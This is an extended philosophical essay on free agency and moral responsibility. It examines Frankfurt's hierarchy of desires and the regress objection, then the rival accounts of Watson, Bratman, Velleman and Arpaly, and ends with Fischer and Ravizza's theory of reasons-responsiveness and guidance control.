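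Rostbøll doubts that the willing addict is free. Suppose that the man came to approve of his craving only because he could not overcome it, and that he sincerely believes he takes the drug because he likes the life. The addiction has then produced the harmony among his desires. Rostbøll draws on Richard Double, who holds that an agent's choices are under his control only if he also meets conditions such as knowing his own mind and being willing to examine his desires critically. Frankfurt's model has no such conditions, so it does not distinguish an addict who has thought his life over from one who has deceived himself.

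Frankfurt tied responsibility to acting of one's own free will, so on his view the unwilling addict is not responsible for taking the drug. In the lectures, Frankfurt adds that this holds only if the addict is really struggling against the craving. If the addict brought the addiction on himself, he is still responsible for that. Frankfurt also said in the lectures that people become responsible only by forming attitudes towards their own motives, which suggests that the wanton addict is not responsible either, even though no part of him objects to what he does.

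### Dworkin's parallel account

Gerald Dworkin independently developed a similar view in "Acting Freely" (1970), proposing that people act freely when they do not mind acting for the reasons that move them. This explains why the woman who hands her purse to a robber does not act freely, since she resents having to act for that reason.

Dworkin later moved away from requiring that people actually identify with their motives. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he described autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. Frankfurt would call an adult who could examine his motives but never does a wanton, but on Dworkin's later view such a person may well be autonomous. Dworkin also thought of autonomy as a feature of a person's life over long periods, so a single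 action against one's will need not count for much.

### Why should a higher-order desire have authority?

Gary Watson raised the best-known objection to Frankfurt in "Free Agency" (1975). A second-order volition is just another desire, and Watson asked why someone could not be a wanton about her second-order volitions. If she does not care which of them prevails, they only add to the desires in conflict.

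A poker player might loathe the craving that takes her to the card table. On Frankfurt's model, her loathing means that she sides with the desire to stay at home. But the loathing might be left over from a strict childhood, and she might not want to be governed by it. It would then be as foreign to her as the craving, even though it is a higher-order attitude.

Requiring her to endorse the loathing as well starts a regress. Suppose that a desire is an agent's own only if she endorses it through a higher-order desire that is also her own. Nobody has infinitely many orders of desire, so there will always be a highest one that she does not endorse. That desire is not her own, so neither are the desires below it, down to the first order. One could exempt the highest desire from the requirement, but this seems arbitrary without a reason to exempt that desire and not the craving.

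### Decisive commitment

Frankfurt anticipated the problem in the 1971 article. He saw no theoretical limit to the number of orders, and remarked that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming desires of ever higher orders. But he thought one could stop without being arbitrary. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work, his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If asked whether he also wants to have this second-order volition, he can properly answer that the question does not arise.

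Watson replied that this is either arbitrary or an admission that orders of desire are not what matters. If a decisive commitment is just a refusal to consider further questions, a stubborn person could make any desire his own by refusing to think about it. If it is something more, the commitment itself makes the desire his own, and it is unclear why it has to concern a desire at all. People usually ask which course of action is worth taking, not which of their desires should move them, and they could commit directly to an action. Watson proposed instead that an agent's standpoint consists in what she values.

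In 1971, Frankfurt did not explain what makes a commitment decisive, so Watson's objection succeeds against that version of his view. Frankfurt later thought he had been "terribly obscure". *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters 2016) quotes this remark from the essay in which Frankfurt tried again to explain it.

### Wholeheartedness

That essay was "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987). As Rostbøll reports, Frankfurt conceded there that a desire has no special authority just because it is of a higher order. He also distinguished two ways people can be divided. The unwilling addict is at odds with a desire he has rejected. Someone else may have higher-order volitions that conflict with one another, and so have no settled position from which to reject anything. To be wholehearted, a person must be free of this second kind of conflict.

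Frankfurt explained why one may stop at some level by comparing identification with arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the result, then check the check, and so on indefinitely. Stopping is not arbitrary once the results agree and she has no doubt that further accurate checks would agree too. Her commitment to the answer is then decisive. Frankfurt thought that a person can likewise stop considering her desires when she finds no conflict or doubt, and that by deciding in favour of a desire at that point, she makes it fully her own.

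This is a good answer to the charge that stopping is arbitrary, but it does less to explain why stopping should make a desire one's own. The column of figures has a correct total whether or not anyone commits herself to it, and each check is evidence of what that total is. But Frankfurt held that the decision itself determines what the person really wants. If so, her earlier reflections could not have been evidence of what she really wanted, because there was not yet any fact about it, and her confidence that further reflection would lead to the same conclusion is only a prediction about herself.

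Defining identification as a kind of decision also has a problem, because people can make decisions they don't identify with, as Michael Bratman pointed out. A man might decide to sell his late mother's house and feel afterwards as if someone else had made the decision. If a decision can be foreign to the person who makes it, it can't be what makes a desire his own, and we would have to ask what makes the decision his own. Rostbøll thinks this is why Frankfurt gave up that definition.

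Other critics doubt that wholeheartedness is good for people. David Velleman discussed Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. As Peeters recounts, Velleman argued that the man fell ill because he tried to cut himself off from his hatred, as Frankfurt seems to recommend. Frankfurt replied that the Rat Man had repressed his hatred, whereas one can disown a desire while remaining fully aware of it. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, argue that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing, so wholeheartedness is not an ideal. These criticisms do not affect the regress, because a desire may still be fully one's own only when one is undivided, even if being divided is sometimes healthier.

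### Satisfaction

In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt tried to end the regress without relying on any mental act. He now held that an agent identifies with a desire when she endorses it through a higher-order desire with which she is satisfied. Satisfaction is a state of her whole psychology, which Peeters quotes him as defining as "the absence of any tendency or inclination" to change her condition. She need not approve of her condition or believe that it is good, and she may know that it could be better.

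The definition does stop the regress. If satisfaction were a further attitude, one could ask whether the agent was satisfied with that attitude, and so on. That question doesn't arise for the absence of a tendency.

But a wanton has no interest in changing its motives either. Frankfurt saw this problem and added that the lack of interest must be reflective, meaning that it results from the agent's understanding and evaluation of her own condition. Rostbøll objects that this brings back what the definition was meant to avoid. It is hard to see how someone could evaluate her own condition without taking an attitude towards it, and Frankfurt had said in 1987 that he did not know how to explain self-reflection without a hierarchy of desires.

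Frankfurt can still distinguish the satisfied person from a wanton, because she has a second-order volition and a wanton has none. She needs satisfaction only at the top of the hierarchy, where it has to stop. But Watson was asking about the top, and Frankfurt's answer there is that a desire is her own unless something in her opposes it. He seems to have accepted this, since in the lectures he described identification as largely "the default condition" and thought that people can accept a motive "in weary resignation" as well as with approval.

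This makes a further objection of Velleman's more pressing. He pointed out that someone may have no tendency to change because she is depressed. Suppose the unwilling addict, after twenty years of failure, is too worn out to fight his craving or even to wish it away. He does not identify with it by the standard of 1992, since he has no higher-order desire in its favour. But he seems to identify with it by the standard of the lectures, because he has resigned himself to it and no longer tries to distance himself from it. Most people would say that the addiction had defeated him. Frankfurt could reply that exhaustion is not consent, but he would then need to say what consent involves, which satisfaction was supposed to make unnecessary.

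### Caring and volitional necessity

Frankfurt's later work gave a larger role to caring. Someone may be willing to act on an idle urge to flick away a crumb without caring about it, and she would not mind if the urge disappeared. In the lectures, Frankfurt explained that to care about something is to want to go on wanting it. A person who cares about her work feels that she has lapsed if she neglects it, and if her desire to do it begins to fade, she is disposed to revive that desire. Caring thus connects her desires over time, while a free will requires harmony among them at one time.

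An agent can't always choose what to care about. Parents, for example, cannot stop loving their children by deciding to. Frankfurt calls it "volitional necessity" when what people care about leaves them unable to bring themselves to act otherwise. In *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love*, Frankfurt (2009) describes actions that are wholly voluntary although the agent has no real alternative. His best-known example is Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could do no other. Luther was physically able to recant but could not bring himself to.

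If a person can't help caring about some things, she does not have to choose where to stop. Frankfurt also argued that everyone needs such a stopping point. To work out what she should care about, a person needs some idea of what matters, and he thought that things matter to her only because of what she already cares about. If she set aside all of her concerns to judge them neutrally, she would have nothing left to judge them by. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask for an authority that does not depend on any of her attitudes.

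The unwilling addict cannot help craving the drug, so Frankfurt has to explain why Luther's inability is part of who he is while the addict's is an affliction. His answer was that a person under volitional necessity has no wish to be able to act otherwise, while the unwilling addict badly wants to be able to. This difference is real, but the answer again relies on the absence of opposition, so caring does not replace satisfaction as what ends the regress. The willing addict also remains just as troubling, because he is disposed to revive his craving if it fades, which is how Frankfurt came to describe caring.

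### Does identification come in degrees?

An agent seems either to identify with a desire or not, and Frankfurt's lectures support this reading. He said that a person who identifies with a desire gives it some place in the order of her preferences, however low, while a person who disowns it gives it none. He imagined a father who feels a sudden impulse to kill the son he loves. Because the father does not identify with the impulse, he has no reason to shoot, not even a weak one outweighed by his love. So the importance of a desire to someone is not a measure of how far she identifies with it. She may identify completely with her wish for a biscuit and still rank it below nearly everything else.

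One could grade identification by how ambivalent the agent is. A woman who is slightly unsure whether she wants to be moved by ambition would identify with it more than a woman who is evenly torn. In the 1971 article, Frankfurt wrote that a severe conflict among second-order desires could stop someone from identifying "in a sufficiently decisive way" with any first-order desire, which suggests that decisiveness comes in degrees. But he used it to set a threshold, below which the agent is helpless or paralysed. And in 1992, according to Rostbøll, he held that there is no truth about where an ambivalent person stands, in which case there is no degree of identification to grade.

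Satisfaction could also be partial. A person with one faint inclination to change her motives is closer to having no such inclination than a person who is desperate to change them. This is a natural extension of the view, but it conflicts with Frankfurt's wording. He required the absence of any tendency to change, and he described the wholehearted person as "fully satisfied". In the lectures he did say that people are sometimes "more or less content" with what they find in themselves, but he was describing how pleased they are, and he thought that someone who is not especially pleased can still accept a motive as her own.

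Counting motives has the clearest support. Frankfurt wrote in 1971 that adults "may be more or less wanton", and explained that they act more or less often on desires about which they have no second-order volition. This makes wantonness a matter of frequency, much as Shepherd's measure of control is a success rate. But one needs two shares to describe an agent, because she can fail to endorse a motive either by opposing it or by having no view of it:

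share with a volition = (actions about whose motive she has a second-order volition) ÷ (all her actions)

share endorsed = (actions whose motive she wants to be moved by) ÷ (all her actions)

Suppose that Anna had a second-order volition about her motive in 60 of her last 100 actions, and that she acted on the motive she preferred in 45 of these. Her share with a volition is 0.60 and her share endorsed is 0.45. She acted against her volition in 15 cases and did not mind what moved her in the other 40. Ben also acted on the motive he preferred in 45 of 100 actions, but he acted against his volition in the other 55, so his shares are 1.00 and 0.45. He is never wanton, since he always had a volition about his motive. Frankfurt supplied only the idea behind the share with a volition. The share endorsed applies the same method to his notion of having the will one wants.

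The numbers also depend on which of Frankfurt's texts one follows. Under the 1971 definition, someone who makes coffee every morning without any attitude toward her desire for it acts wantonly. If identification is the default, as in the lectures, the desire is her own unless she resists it, and most people would endorse nearly all their motives. Another problem with a simple count is that it treats every action alike, so flicking away a crumb matters as much as leaving a marriage. One could give more weight to actions that affect what the agent cares about, though Frankfurt did not propose this. Without such weighting, the poker player might score 0.95 because she endorses everything she does except going to the card table, where she is losing her savings.

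## Can values, plans or cares explain what makes a motive the agent's own?

Frankfurt's final answer to the regress was that a motive is the agent's own unless something in her opposes it. Several philosophers wanted a more positive answer. They looked for a part of the agent's psychology that settles where she stands, so that an action is fully hers when that part is behind it. Higher-order desires could not do this because an agent might disown them too. Any replacement therefore has to explain why she could not also disown it.

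### What the agent judges worth doing

Watson began "Free Agency" with the simple view that people are free to the extent that they can get what they want. This view seems to leave no room for unfree action. Anyone who does something intentionally wanted to do it in some sense and was evidently able to, so even a compulsive thief would steal freely. Watson kept the view but pointed out that "what one most wants" can mean either what one desires most strongly or what one values most, and the thief gets the first at the expense of the second.

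Two of Watson's examples show how much desiring and valuing can differ. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. A mother bathing her screaming child has a sudden urge to drown it. Neither sees any value in the act, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Such cases are probably rare, as Watson admitted. More often people value what they desire, but their desire is out of proportion to that value, as when someone wants a third drink more than the early night she thinks is more important.

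The difference lies in where a want comes from. A woman may want to eat because she is hungry or because she thinks she should keep up her strength, and her hunger would persist whether or not she thought she should eat. Watson took the distinction from Plato, who thought reason was itself a source of motivation, whereas David Hume thought it only helps people work out how to get what they already want.

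In Watson's terms, an agent's valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what to do, all things considered. Her values are the principles and ends she would put forward, in a calm moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. Her motivational system consists of whatever moves her to act. The two systems must overlap a good deal, because we would doubt that someone held a value if it never moved her. Her action is unfree when her motivational system overrides her valuational system, so that her own will prevents her from doing what she values most.

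This account deals well with the poker player whose loathing for gambling remains from a strict childhood. Watson observed that an upbringing can leave people with attitudes that sound like values but do not reflect their current judgments. For example, someone may feel a strong aversion to divorce while seeing no justification for staying married. Likewise, the poker player's loathing reflects her values only if she also judges that gambling is a poor way to live.

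Watson also had an answer to the regress. A person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others, so she cannot reject them all at once. A value she has sincerely rejected is no longer one of her values. This answer is better than Frankfurt's appeal to decisive commitment because it explains why nobody can disown her whole system of values. However, it does not show that every value in the system is fully her own. Velleman objected that people can be alienated from their values too. A lawyer may sincerely judge that her career is worthwhile, yet feel on her way to the office that this judgement has nothing to do with her.

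### Wholehearted action against one's judgement

Watson himself came to doubt the account in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987). He thought he had been wrong to equate valuing something with judging it good. People can fail to care about what they judge to be good, as the lawyer does. They can also throw themselves into something because it is fun or thrilling, without judging it best and without regretting it.

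Suppose that a father of two climbs dangerous mountains. He admits that he can't defend the risk and that it would be better to stay at home, but he sets off delighted. By the 1975 standard, he acts as unfreely as the compulsive thief, because his motive has overridden his judgement. But he isn't struggling against anything, and it would be odd to say that his own will is an obstacle to him.

One could reply that he must value climbing more than he admits. But if people value whatever they throw themselves into, valuing no longer means judging something worth doing. We would then need to explain what it is to throw oneself into something, which is the question about identification again. Watson conceded that he had no satisfactory answer to it.

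A footnote in "Free Agency" also notes that the distinction between valuing and desiring does not separate weakness of will from compulsion, because in both cases the agent acts on a desire against her own judgement. On this account, a student who watches television when she thinks she should revise is in the same position as the thief, but most people would say that only the student could have resisted.

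### Policies about what to count as a reason

Michael Bratman looks for the agent's standpoint in her plans. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he starts from three features of adult human agents: they reflect on their motives, they make plans and policies that organise what they do, and they see themselves as persisting through projects they begin, develop and complete. He proposes that planning explains how reflection can have authority.

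A policy is a general plan for what to do in a certain kind of situation, such as a plan to save part of one's salary every month. Bratman calls a policy self-governing when it concerns which desires to treat as reasons in deciding what to do. A man who takes offence easily might have a policy of giving no weight to his desire for revenge when he answers a colleague. He will still feel the desire, but he will not treat it as a reason for a cutting reply.

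Bratman explains the authority of these policies by drawing on John Locke's approach to personal identity. On Lockean theories, someone remains the same person over the years because of connections in her psychology, such as the one between an intention she forms now and what she later does about it. Plans and policies create many of these connections. If the man adopts his policy in March, it will still shape what he writes in October. According to *Structures of Agency*, a review of Bratman's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, such intentions are central to what makes someone one person over time, so when they control the man's desires, the man himself is in control. Ordinary intentions are not enough, since people can form an intention out of weakness and feel alienated from the resulting action.

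Bratman hopes this will stop the regress. The man does not need a further policy in favour of his policy, because its authority comes from what it does in his life. Bratman adds only that the man must be satisfied with it, meaning that none of his other self-governing policies conflicts with it. Frankfurt also appealed to the absence of opposition, but Bratman applies this condition to something that already has a claim to authority.

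The difference matters for the unwilling addict who is too worn out to fight his craving. Frankfurt's later account seemed to count that craving as the addict's own. Bratman can deny this, because the addict has given up without adopting a policy of treating the craving as a reason. But an addict might adopt such a policy only out of despair, and Bratman would then have to say whether it has the same authority as any other policy.

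The weakest step in Bratman's account is from a policy's role in organising a life over time to its authority now. Suppose that for thirty years a woman has had a policy of putting her family's wishes before her own. It has organised her life as well as any policy could, and she has no other policy that conflicts with it. One day she begins to feel that she has been living someone else's life. Bratman could say that she is on the way to forming a competing policy. But her doubt already seems to express where she stands, before it has organised any part of her life.

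Bratman also uses the idea of a standpoint to explain why people should keep their intentions consistent. According to Brunero's *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, Bratman argues that an agent governs herself only if she has a standpoint, and that inconsistent intentions leave her without one. Brunero objects to this argument, and it does seem too strong for ordinary muddles, since a doctor who has agreed to be in two places at noon may be clear about what matters to her.

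### Where is the agent?

Velleman raised a more basic problem in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992). *Agency and Alienation* quotes his description of it as the problem "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". The standard story traces a chain of causes from a person's desires to her movements, but it never mentions the person doing anything.

Velleman illustrated the problem with a quarrel. A man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. His remarks become sharper, the friend takes offence, and they part in anger. The man later realises that he had built up grievances and wanted to end the friendship, and that this desire produced his remarks. The desire led to behaviour suited to ending the friendship, as the standard story requires. Yet the man feels that the remarks came from his resentment and that he took no real part in making them.

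We think of the agent as reviewing her motives and siding with some against others. Velleman thought that some mental state must play this part, rather than the agent as a special kind of cause, separate from the events in her mind. Higher-order desires and values cannot play it, because the agent can review them too. The state must be one that she could not review without already relying on it.

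His candidate was a desire to act in accordance with reasons. If a woman asks whether she should go on being moved by this desire, she is asking for a reason, so the desire is already moving her. She could lose it only by ceasing to weigh reasons, and then she would no longer be an agent in the full sense. When she finds that her reasons favour one motive over a stronger one, the desire adds its force to the weaker motive, which may then prevail. In the quarrel, the man's desire to act in accordance with reasons did not add its force to his motive, because he did not know what he was doing.

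This is the most direct reply to the regress, but it depends on an ambiguity. If the desire is to act for some reason or other, then plausibly nobody can lose it and remain an agent. But a person can satisfy it by acting on any of her motives, so it does not help her choose between them. A desire to act for the *best* reasons would favour one motive over another, but people can lose that desire, at least for a while, and still act. A smoker may light a cigarette knowing full well that she has better reasons not to. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* describes such weakness as the source of the best-known arguments against the view that practical reasoning always proceeds under the guise of a justification. Velleman can say that the smoker acts, but less than fully. But lighting the cigarette still seems much more her own doing than the quarrel was the man's.

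Velleman also described reasons as considerations that make an action intelligible to the person who performs it, and he came to think that all action has an aim. *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (Velleman 2014) argues that we can act for reasons only because something counts as success in any action. If the aim is to do what makes sense to oneself, the smoker may well achieve it, because she knows her habits. But this version seems too easy to satisfy, because the unwilling addict also understands perfectly well why he takes the drug, and it still isn't what he wants to do.

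*Agency and Alienation* rejects the search. On this view, the agent seems to be missing only because philosophers assume that they must explain action by events in the mind, when they should start with a person living in a world. That may be a good reason not to look for a part of the mind that stands in for the agent, but the original question remains. A whole person takes the drug whether the addict is willing or unwilling, and we still want to know how the two addicts differ.

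### Huckleberry Finn

All of these accounts rely on reflection, whether in judging what is worthwhile, adopting policies or weighing reasons. Huck's case in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884) makes this look like a mistake. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has learned to think of helping Jim as theft, and he sets off to turn Jim in. When two men hunting for runaways stop him, he can't do it. He leads them to believe the man on his raft is his father, who has smallpox, and they keep away. Afterwards, Huck thinks he did wrong because he was too weak to do right.

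Huck acts unfreely by Watson's 1975 standard, because he acts on a feeling against his judgement. He has no policy of treating his friendship with Jim as a reason to break the law, and his desire to act for what he sees as the best reasons should have inclined him to help the slave-hunters. Yet many readers think Huck deserves credit for what he does.

In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) call this inverse akrasia. Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting against one's own judgement, and it is inverse when the judgement is mistaken and the action is right. They argue that theories which identify the "Real Self" with reflective reason or higher-order volitions cannot explain why such an agent deserves praise. They think praise and blame depend on how well the beliefs and desires behind an action are integrated into the agent's whole personality. Beliefs and desires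 are well integrated when they are deep and do not conflict with other deep ones. If Huck's concern for Jim shapes much of what he feels and notices on the journey, it may be a larger part of him than the morality he has picked up from his neighbours.

This verdict depends on what moved him. If Huck had lied because the men frightened him, he would have done the right thing only by luck. To praise him, we have to suppose that he responded to a moral reason without recognising it as one. Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that the novel does not support the lessons that Jonathan Bennett and Nomy Arpaly have drawn from Huck, and that its final part makes this especially clear. In that part, Jim is a prisoner, and Huck helps Tom Sawyer turn the rescue into an elaborate game when they could have freed Jim far more simply. A boy with a deep concern for Jim would surely have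 objected more. Clarke's reading does not refute Arpaly and Schroeder, since they could make their point with an invented boy who behaves better, but it does suggest that a single scene is weak evidence of how deep a motive goes.

Critics can also reverse the example. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* argues against accounts on which a person's real self consists of what she truly cares about, not what she endorses. Suppose Huck had used self-control (*enkrasia* in Greek) to overcome his affection and handed Jim over because he thought it was right. If his real self included only his affection, the betrayal would not express him, and it would be hard to explain why he was to blame. The whole-self view handles this case better than an account based on cares alone, because his moral beliefs are also part of his personality. He would deserve some blame, though less than a slave-hunter who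 felt nothing for Jim.

### Caring without reflection

Frankfurt held that caring requires an attitude towards one's own desires. Agnieszka Jaworska argues in *Caring and Internality* (2007) that neither caring nor having a motive that is one's own depends on reflection. She points out that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care about things. A small boy who cares about his sister is upset when she is ill, cheers up when she recovers and brings her his favourite toy, although he may have no view about his desire to help her. Jaworska accepts Bratman's idea that a person's own attitudes are those that tie her life together over time, but she thinks emotional patterns like the boy's do this without any policy.

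Chandra Sripada also identifies an agent's deep self with her cares. In a 2016 paper, he treats caring as a distinctive attitude with a different psychological role from belief or ordinary desire. Roughly, an action expresses the agent's deep self if one of her cares motivates it, even if she acts without deliberating and thinks she should do something else. So she can be responsible for spontaneous, uncharacteristic and weak-willed actions, which were difficult for earlier accounts.

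This seems right for the student who watches television because she cares about her comfort. It also gives the expected verdicts on Frankfurt's addicts, since the willing addict cares about the drug and the unwilling one merely craves it. McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, accepts that these verdicts may be correct, but objects that the account holds real people responsible for relapses while they are struggling to recover. A woman who is trying to stop drinking may go back to the pub because she misses her friends. Her relapse then expresses her care for her friends but conflicts with her care about staying sober, and it would be misleading to report only the first.

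Young children raise a different difficulty for Sripada. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers generally take very young children to lack the powers of morally responsible agents. Jaworska can agree, because she is explaining what makes a motive the child's own. Sripada, however, offers a theory of responsibility. If the boy's cares make up a deep self, Sripada needs a further condition to explain why the boy is not responsible when he hits another child to protect his sister.

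These arguments all use intuitions about praise and blame to identify which motives are an agent's own. However, Reis-Dennis (2017), in *Responsibility and the shallow self*, argues that anger and resentment can be justified even when an action reveals nothing significant about the agent's judgements, cares or quality of will. If he is right, we can blame someone for a lapse without finding a deep motive behind it. Huck's deserving praise would also be weaker evidence about his real self than the debate has assumed.

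### Degrees of integration

The accounts imply different verdicts on the same cases. Only the whole-self view includes degree in its definition. For the other accounts, the last column mostly lists natural extensions.

| What settles where the agent stands | A weak-willed action | A young child's motive | How ownership could vary in degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Unfree, like a compulsive one | Not yet backed by values | How far values and motives agree |
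| Self-governing policies | Not self-governed | Not yet covered by a policy | How many motives the policies cover |
| Desire to act for reasons | Less than full action | Depends on whether the child can weigh reasons | How much the desire contributes |
| Cares | The agent's own if a care motivates it | The child's own if it belongs to a care | How much the agent cares |
| The whole self | The agent's own as far as the motive is integrated | The child's own to some extent | How deep and free of conflict the motive is |

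Watson said that human beings are "only more or less free agents, typically less". He thought that only God, as traditionally conceived, would be free without qualification, because God's motives could never conflict with God's values. Animals have no such conflict either, but on Watson's view that is because they have appetites and no values. So a lack of conflict is not enough to make an agent free, and a measure of freedom would have to depend on whether she has values as well as how often she acts on them.

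Arpaly and Schroeder measure how well integrated a motive is by its depth and its lack of conflict, and a motive can have one without the other. Suppose three nurses each stay late with a frightened patient. The first has cared about her patients for years and has no wish to leave. The second cares just as deeply, but her ambition is equally deep and she resents every hour that keeps her from her research. The third is in a passing good mood and has nothing else to do. The first nurse's motive is the best integrated, but it isn't obvious how to rank the other two, because the second nurse's motive is deeper and the third's faces less conflict. To rank them, we would need to know how much conflict cancels out a given amount of depth, and any answer looks arbitrary.

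The second nurse also poses a problem for measuring praise by integration. On this view she deserves less praise than the first, but many people would give her at least as much because she gave up more to stay. Arpaly's later work puts more weight on the degree of an agent's moral concern. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) asks why the same action earns some people much less praise or blame than others. One example is Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who kisses an image of Christ with an almost sexual passion and dwells on the long gowns of pious ladies, so we suspect that her devotion has little to do with goodness. If praise depends on concern, the second nurse could deserve as much as the first, since a rival ambition need not reduce her concern for the patient.

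Neither integration nor concern measures how much power an agent has over what she does. In *Perpetual Openness*, Evanston (2023) distinguishes between governing *from* the self, which presupposes a self that already has authority, and governing *the* self, and argues that the most robust autonomy consists in the second. Huck's lie may have come from deep within him, but he had tried to govern himself by his judgement and failed. He could therefore be highly integrated and still govern himself poorly.

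## What does it take for an action to respond to reasons?

On Watson's account, the student who watches television instead of revising is no freer than the compulsive thief, although she seems able to resist and he does not. One way to explain the difference is to ask what each would do in other circumstances. The student would switch the television off if her exam were in an hour, or if a friend rang in tears. The thief might go on stealing even with a police officer watching. On this approach, control depends on whether an action responds to the reasons for and against it.

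Susan Wolf and R. Jay Wallace developed early versions of the approach. In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), Wolf considered cases such as hypnosis, kleptomania and action under duress, as Fischer and Ravizza (1992) recount in their review. She held that agents must be able to form their values in the light of what is true and good, as well as act on them. Wallace argued in 1994 that it is unfair to hold people to moral demands if they can't grasp moral reasons and regulate their behaviour by them.

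Fischer and Ravizza set out the most influential version in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). It is a theory of moral responsibility, which they usually take, following Peter Strawson, to mean being an apt target for attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and respect. Someone can be responsible in this sense without deserving praise or blame. Fischer illustrated this in a 1987 essay (published in Polish as *Zdolność reagowania na racje a odpowiedzialność moralna*, Fischer 2021) with two bank tellers who hand over money at gunpoint. One has an irresistible urge to comply, so he is not responsible. The other has no such urge, so he is responsible for handing over the money, though nobody should blame him.

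### Guidance control

In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) distinguishes two kinds of control with the example of a driver who turns right. Normally, the driver has guidance control because he actually steers the car to the right, and he also has regulative control because he could have steered it elsewhere. Now suppose the steering has a fault he doesn't know about, and the car would have veered right in exactly the same way if he had tried to turn left. He never tries, so the fault makes no difference to how he drives. He has lost regulative control but still has guidance control, and Fischer thinks moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

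One of Fischer's motives is that responsibility should not depend on a discovery in physics. If physicists found that the laws of nature fix what happens with a probability of 100 per cent rather than 99, he would still regard himself and other people as responsible agents. He admits that this only shows what a good theory would look like and is no evidence that the theory is true.

The driver could at least have tried to turn left. In Frankfurt's example, Black removes even that possibility by stepping in before Jones decides. But Black needs some sign to act on, such as a blush or a furrowed brow, and critics have replied that Jones therefore still has an alternative, since he might have blushed. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) assumes for the sake of argument that someone with no alternatives is, for that reason, not responsible. He answers that it is hard to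 believe the mere possibility of an involuntary blush would make that person responsible. William Rowe objected that Fischer defines the alternatives that matter so as to exclude this one. Fischer conceded that his argument is not decisive, but it has some force, because Jones does not control whether he blushes. An incompatibilist can still say that the possible blush matters as a sign that the past did not determine what Jones did, but Fischer treats that as a separate question.

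If Fischer is right that Jones is responsible, responsiveness to reasons cannot depend on what Jones would have done if there had been strong reasons not to kill Smith, because Black would have made him do it anyway. Fischer and Ravizza therefore look at the mechanism, meaning the process that actually led to the action. Jones acted from ordinary deliberation. If Black had intervened, a different mechanism, direct stimulation of the brain, would have produced the killing. To test for responsiveness, we hold the actual mechanism fixed, imagine that there were good reasons to do something else, and work out whether the agent would have recognised them and acted on them.

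These imagined scenarios help describe what the actual process was like, so the agent need not have been able to bring them about. A glass wrapped in thick foam will not break if dropped, but it is still fragile, since it would break without the foam. Similarly, Jones's deliberation might have been responsive to reasons even though Black made sure that no reason could have changed the outcome.

So an agent has guidance control of an action when the action comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism to be her own because someone could secretly stimulate a person's brain in a way that happened to respond to reasons. Whether a mechanism is the agent's own depends on her past.

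### Strong and weak responsiveness

Fischer's 1987 essay defines two standards for how responsive the mechanism must be. Both concern what he calls a sufficient reason to do otherwise, which is a reason good enough to justify doing something else.

A mechanism is strongly responsive if, given a sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same kind of mechanism operating, the agent would recognise the reason, choose in accordance with it and act on that choice. An agent can fail at any of these three steps. Some people with delusions fail to recognise the reasons there are. Some people with compulsions or phobias recognise the reasons but do not choose accordingly. Others choose accordingly but cannot carry out the choice, which is a failure of execution in Shepherd's sense.

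In Fischer's view, anyone who acts from a strongly responsive mechanism is responsible, but many people are responsible without meeting this standard. Suppose a man steals a book from a shop, knowing that it is wrong and that he will be caught. He recognises that he has sufficient reason not to steal the book but steals it anyway, so his mechanism is not strongly responsive. The same is true of anyone who acts out of weakness of will, so if responsibility required strong responsiveness, weakness of will would always be an excuse.

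The strong responsiveness standard even excludes people who do nothing wrong. Fischer imagines going to a basketball game when he has every reason to go. The most likely reason for him to stay home would have been a manuscript deadline, and he is weak enough that he would have gone anyway. There was no deadline, so he did not act weakly. But his mechanism still fails the test, because strong responsiveness depends on what he would do in the scenarios most like the actual one in which he has sufficient reason to stay home. He gives a similar example about an afternoon of charity work, for which he seems to deserve praise even if he would have gone on with it when he ought to have been writing. Fischer compares strong responsiveness to what Robert Nozick called tracking value, which may be a great virtue but is not required for responsibility.

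Weak responsiveness requires only some possible scenario in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and he does otherwise. This scenario may be quite unlike the actual one. Fischer would have stayed at home if the ticket had cost 1,000 dollars, so his mechanism was weakly responsive. Some threat or appeal would presumably have made the book thief put the book back, so his mechanism was weakly responsive too.

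But this standard is too easy to meet. Fischer and Ravizza describe an insane man who attacks the passengers on a ferry with a saber. Nothing that would stop an ordinary person would stop him, but he would have put the saber down if he had noticed a passenger smoking a particular kind of pipe. If we stipulate that the pipe smoking was a sufficient reason to stop, his mechanism is weakly responsive, and he would count as responsible for the killings because of a quirk that only makes him seem more deranged.

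### An intelligible pattern

Requiring several exceptions would not help. In Michael McKenna's example, Edwina would have refrained from helping Edward only if he had been wearing a Yankees cap, had just been singing a Beatles song, or had smelled of garlic. She would respond to three reasons, but together they make no more sense than one does alone. *Responsibility and Control* contains the same observation.

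The saber killer does not grasp how reasons fit together. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, adapt an example from Fischer and Ravizza. Eric sees that 1,000 dollars is too much to pay for a seat at the Super Bowl, but he would see nothing against paying 1,001 dollars, or 2,000, or 5,000. He has recognised a reason without understanding it, because anyone who understood it would see that a higher price is a stronger reason of the same sort.

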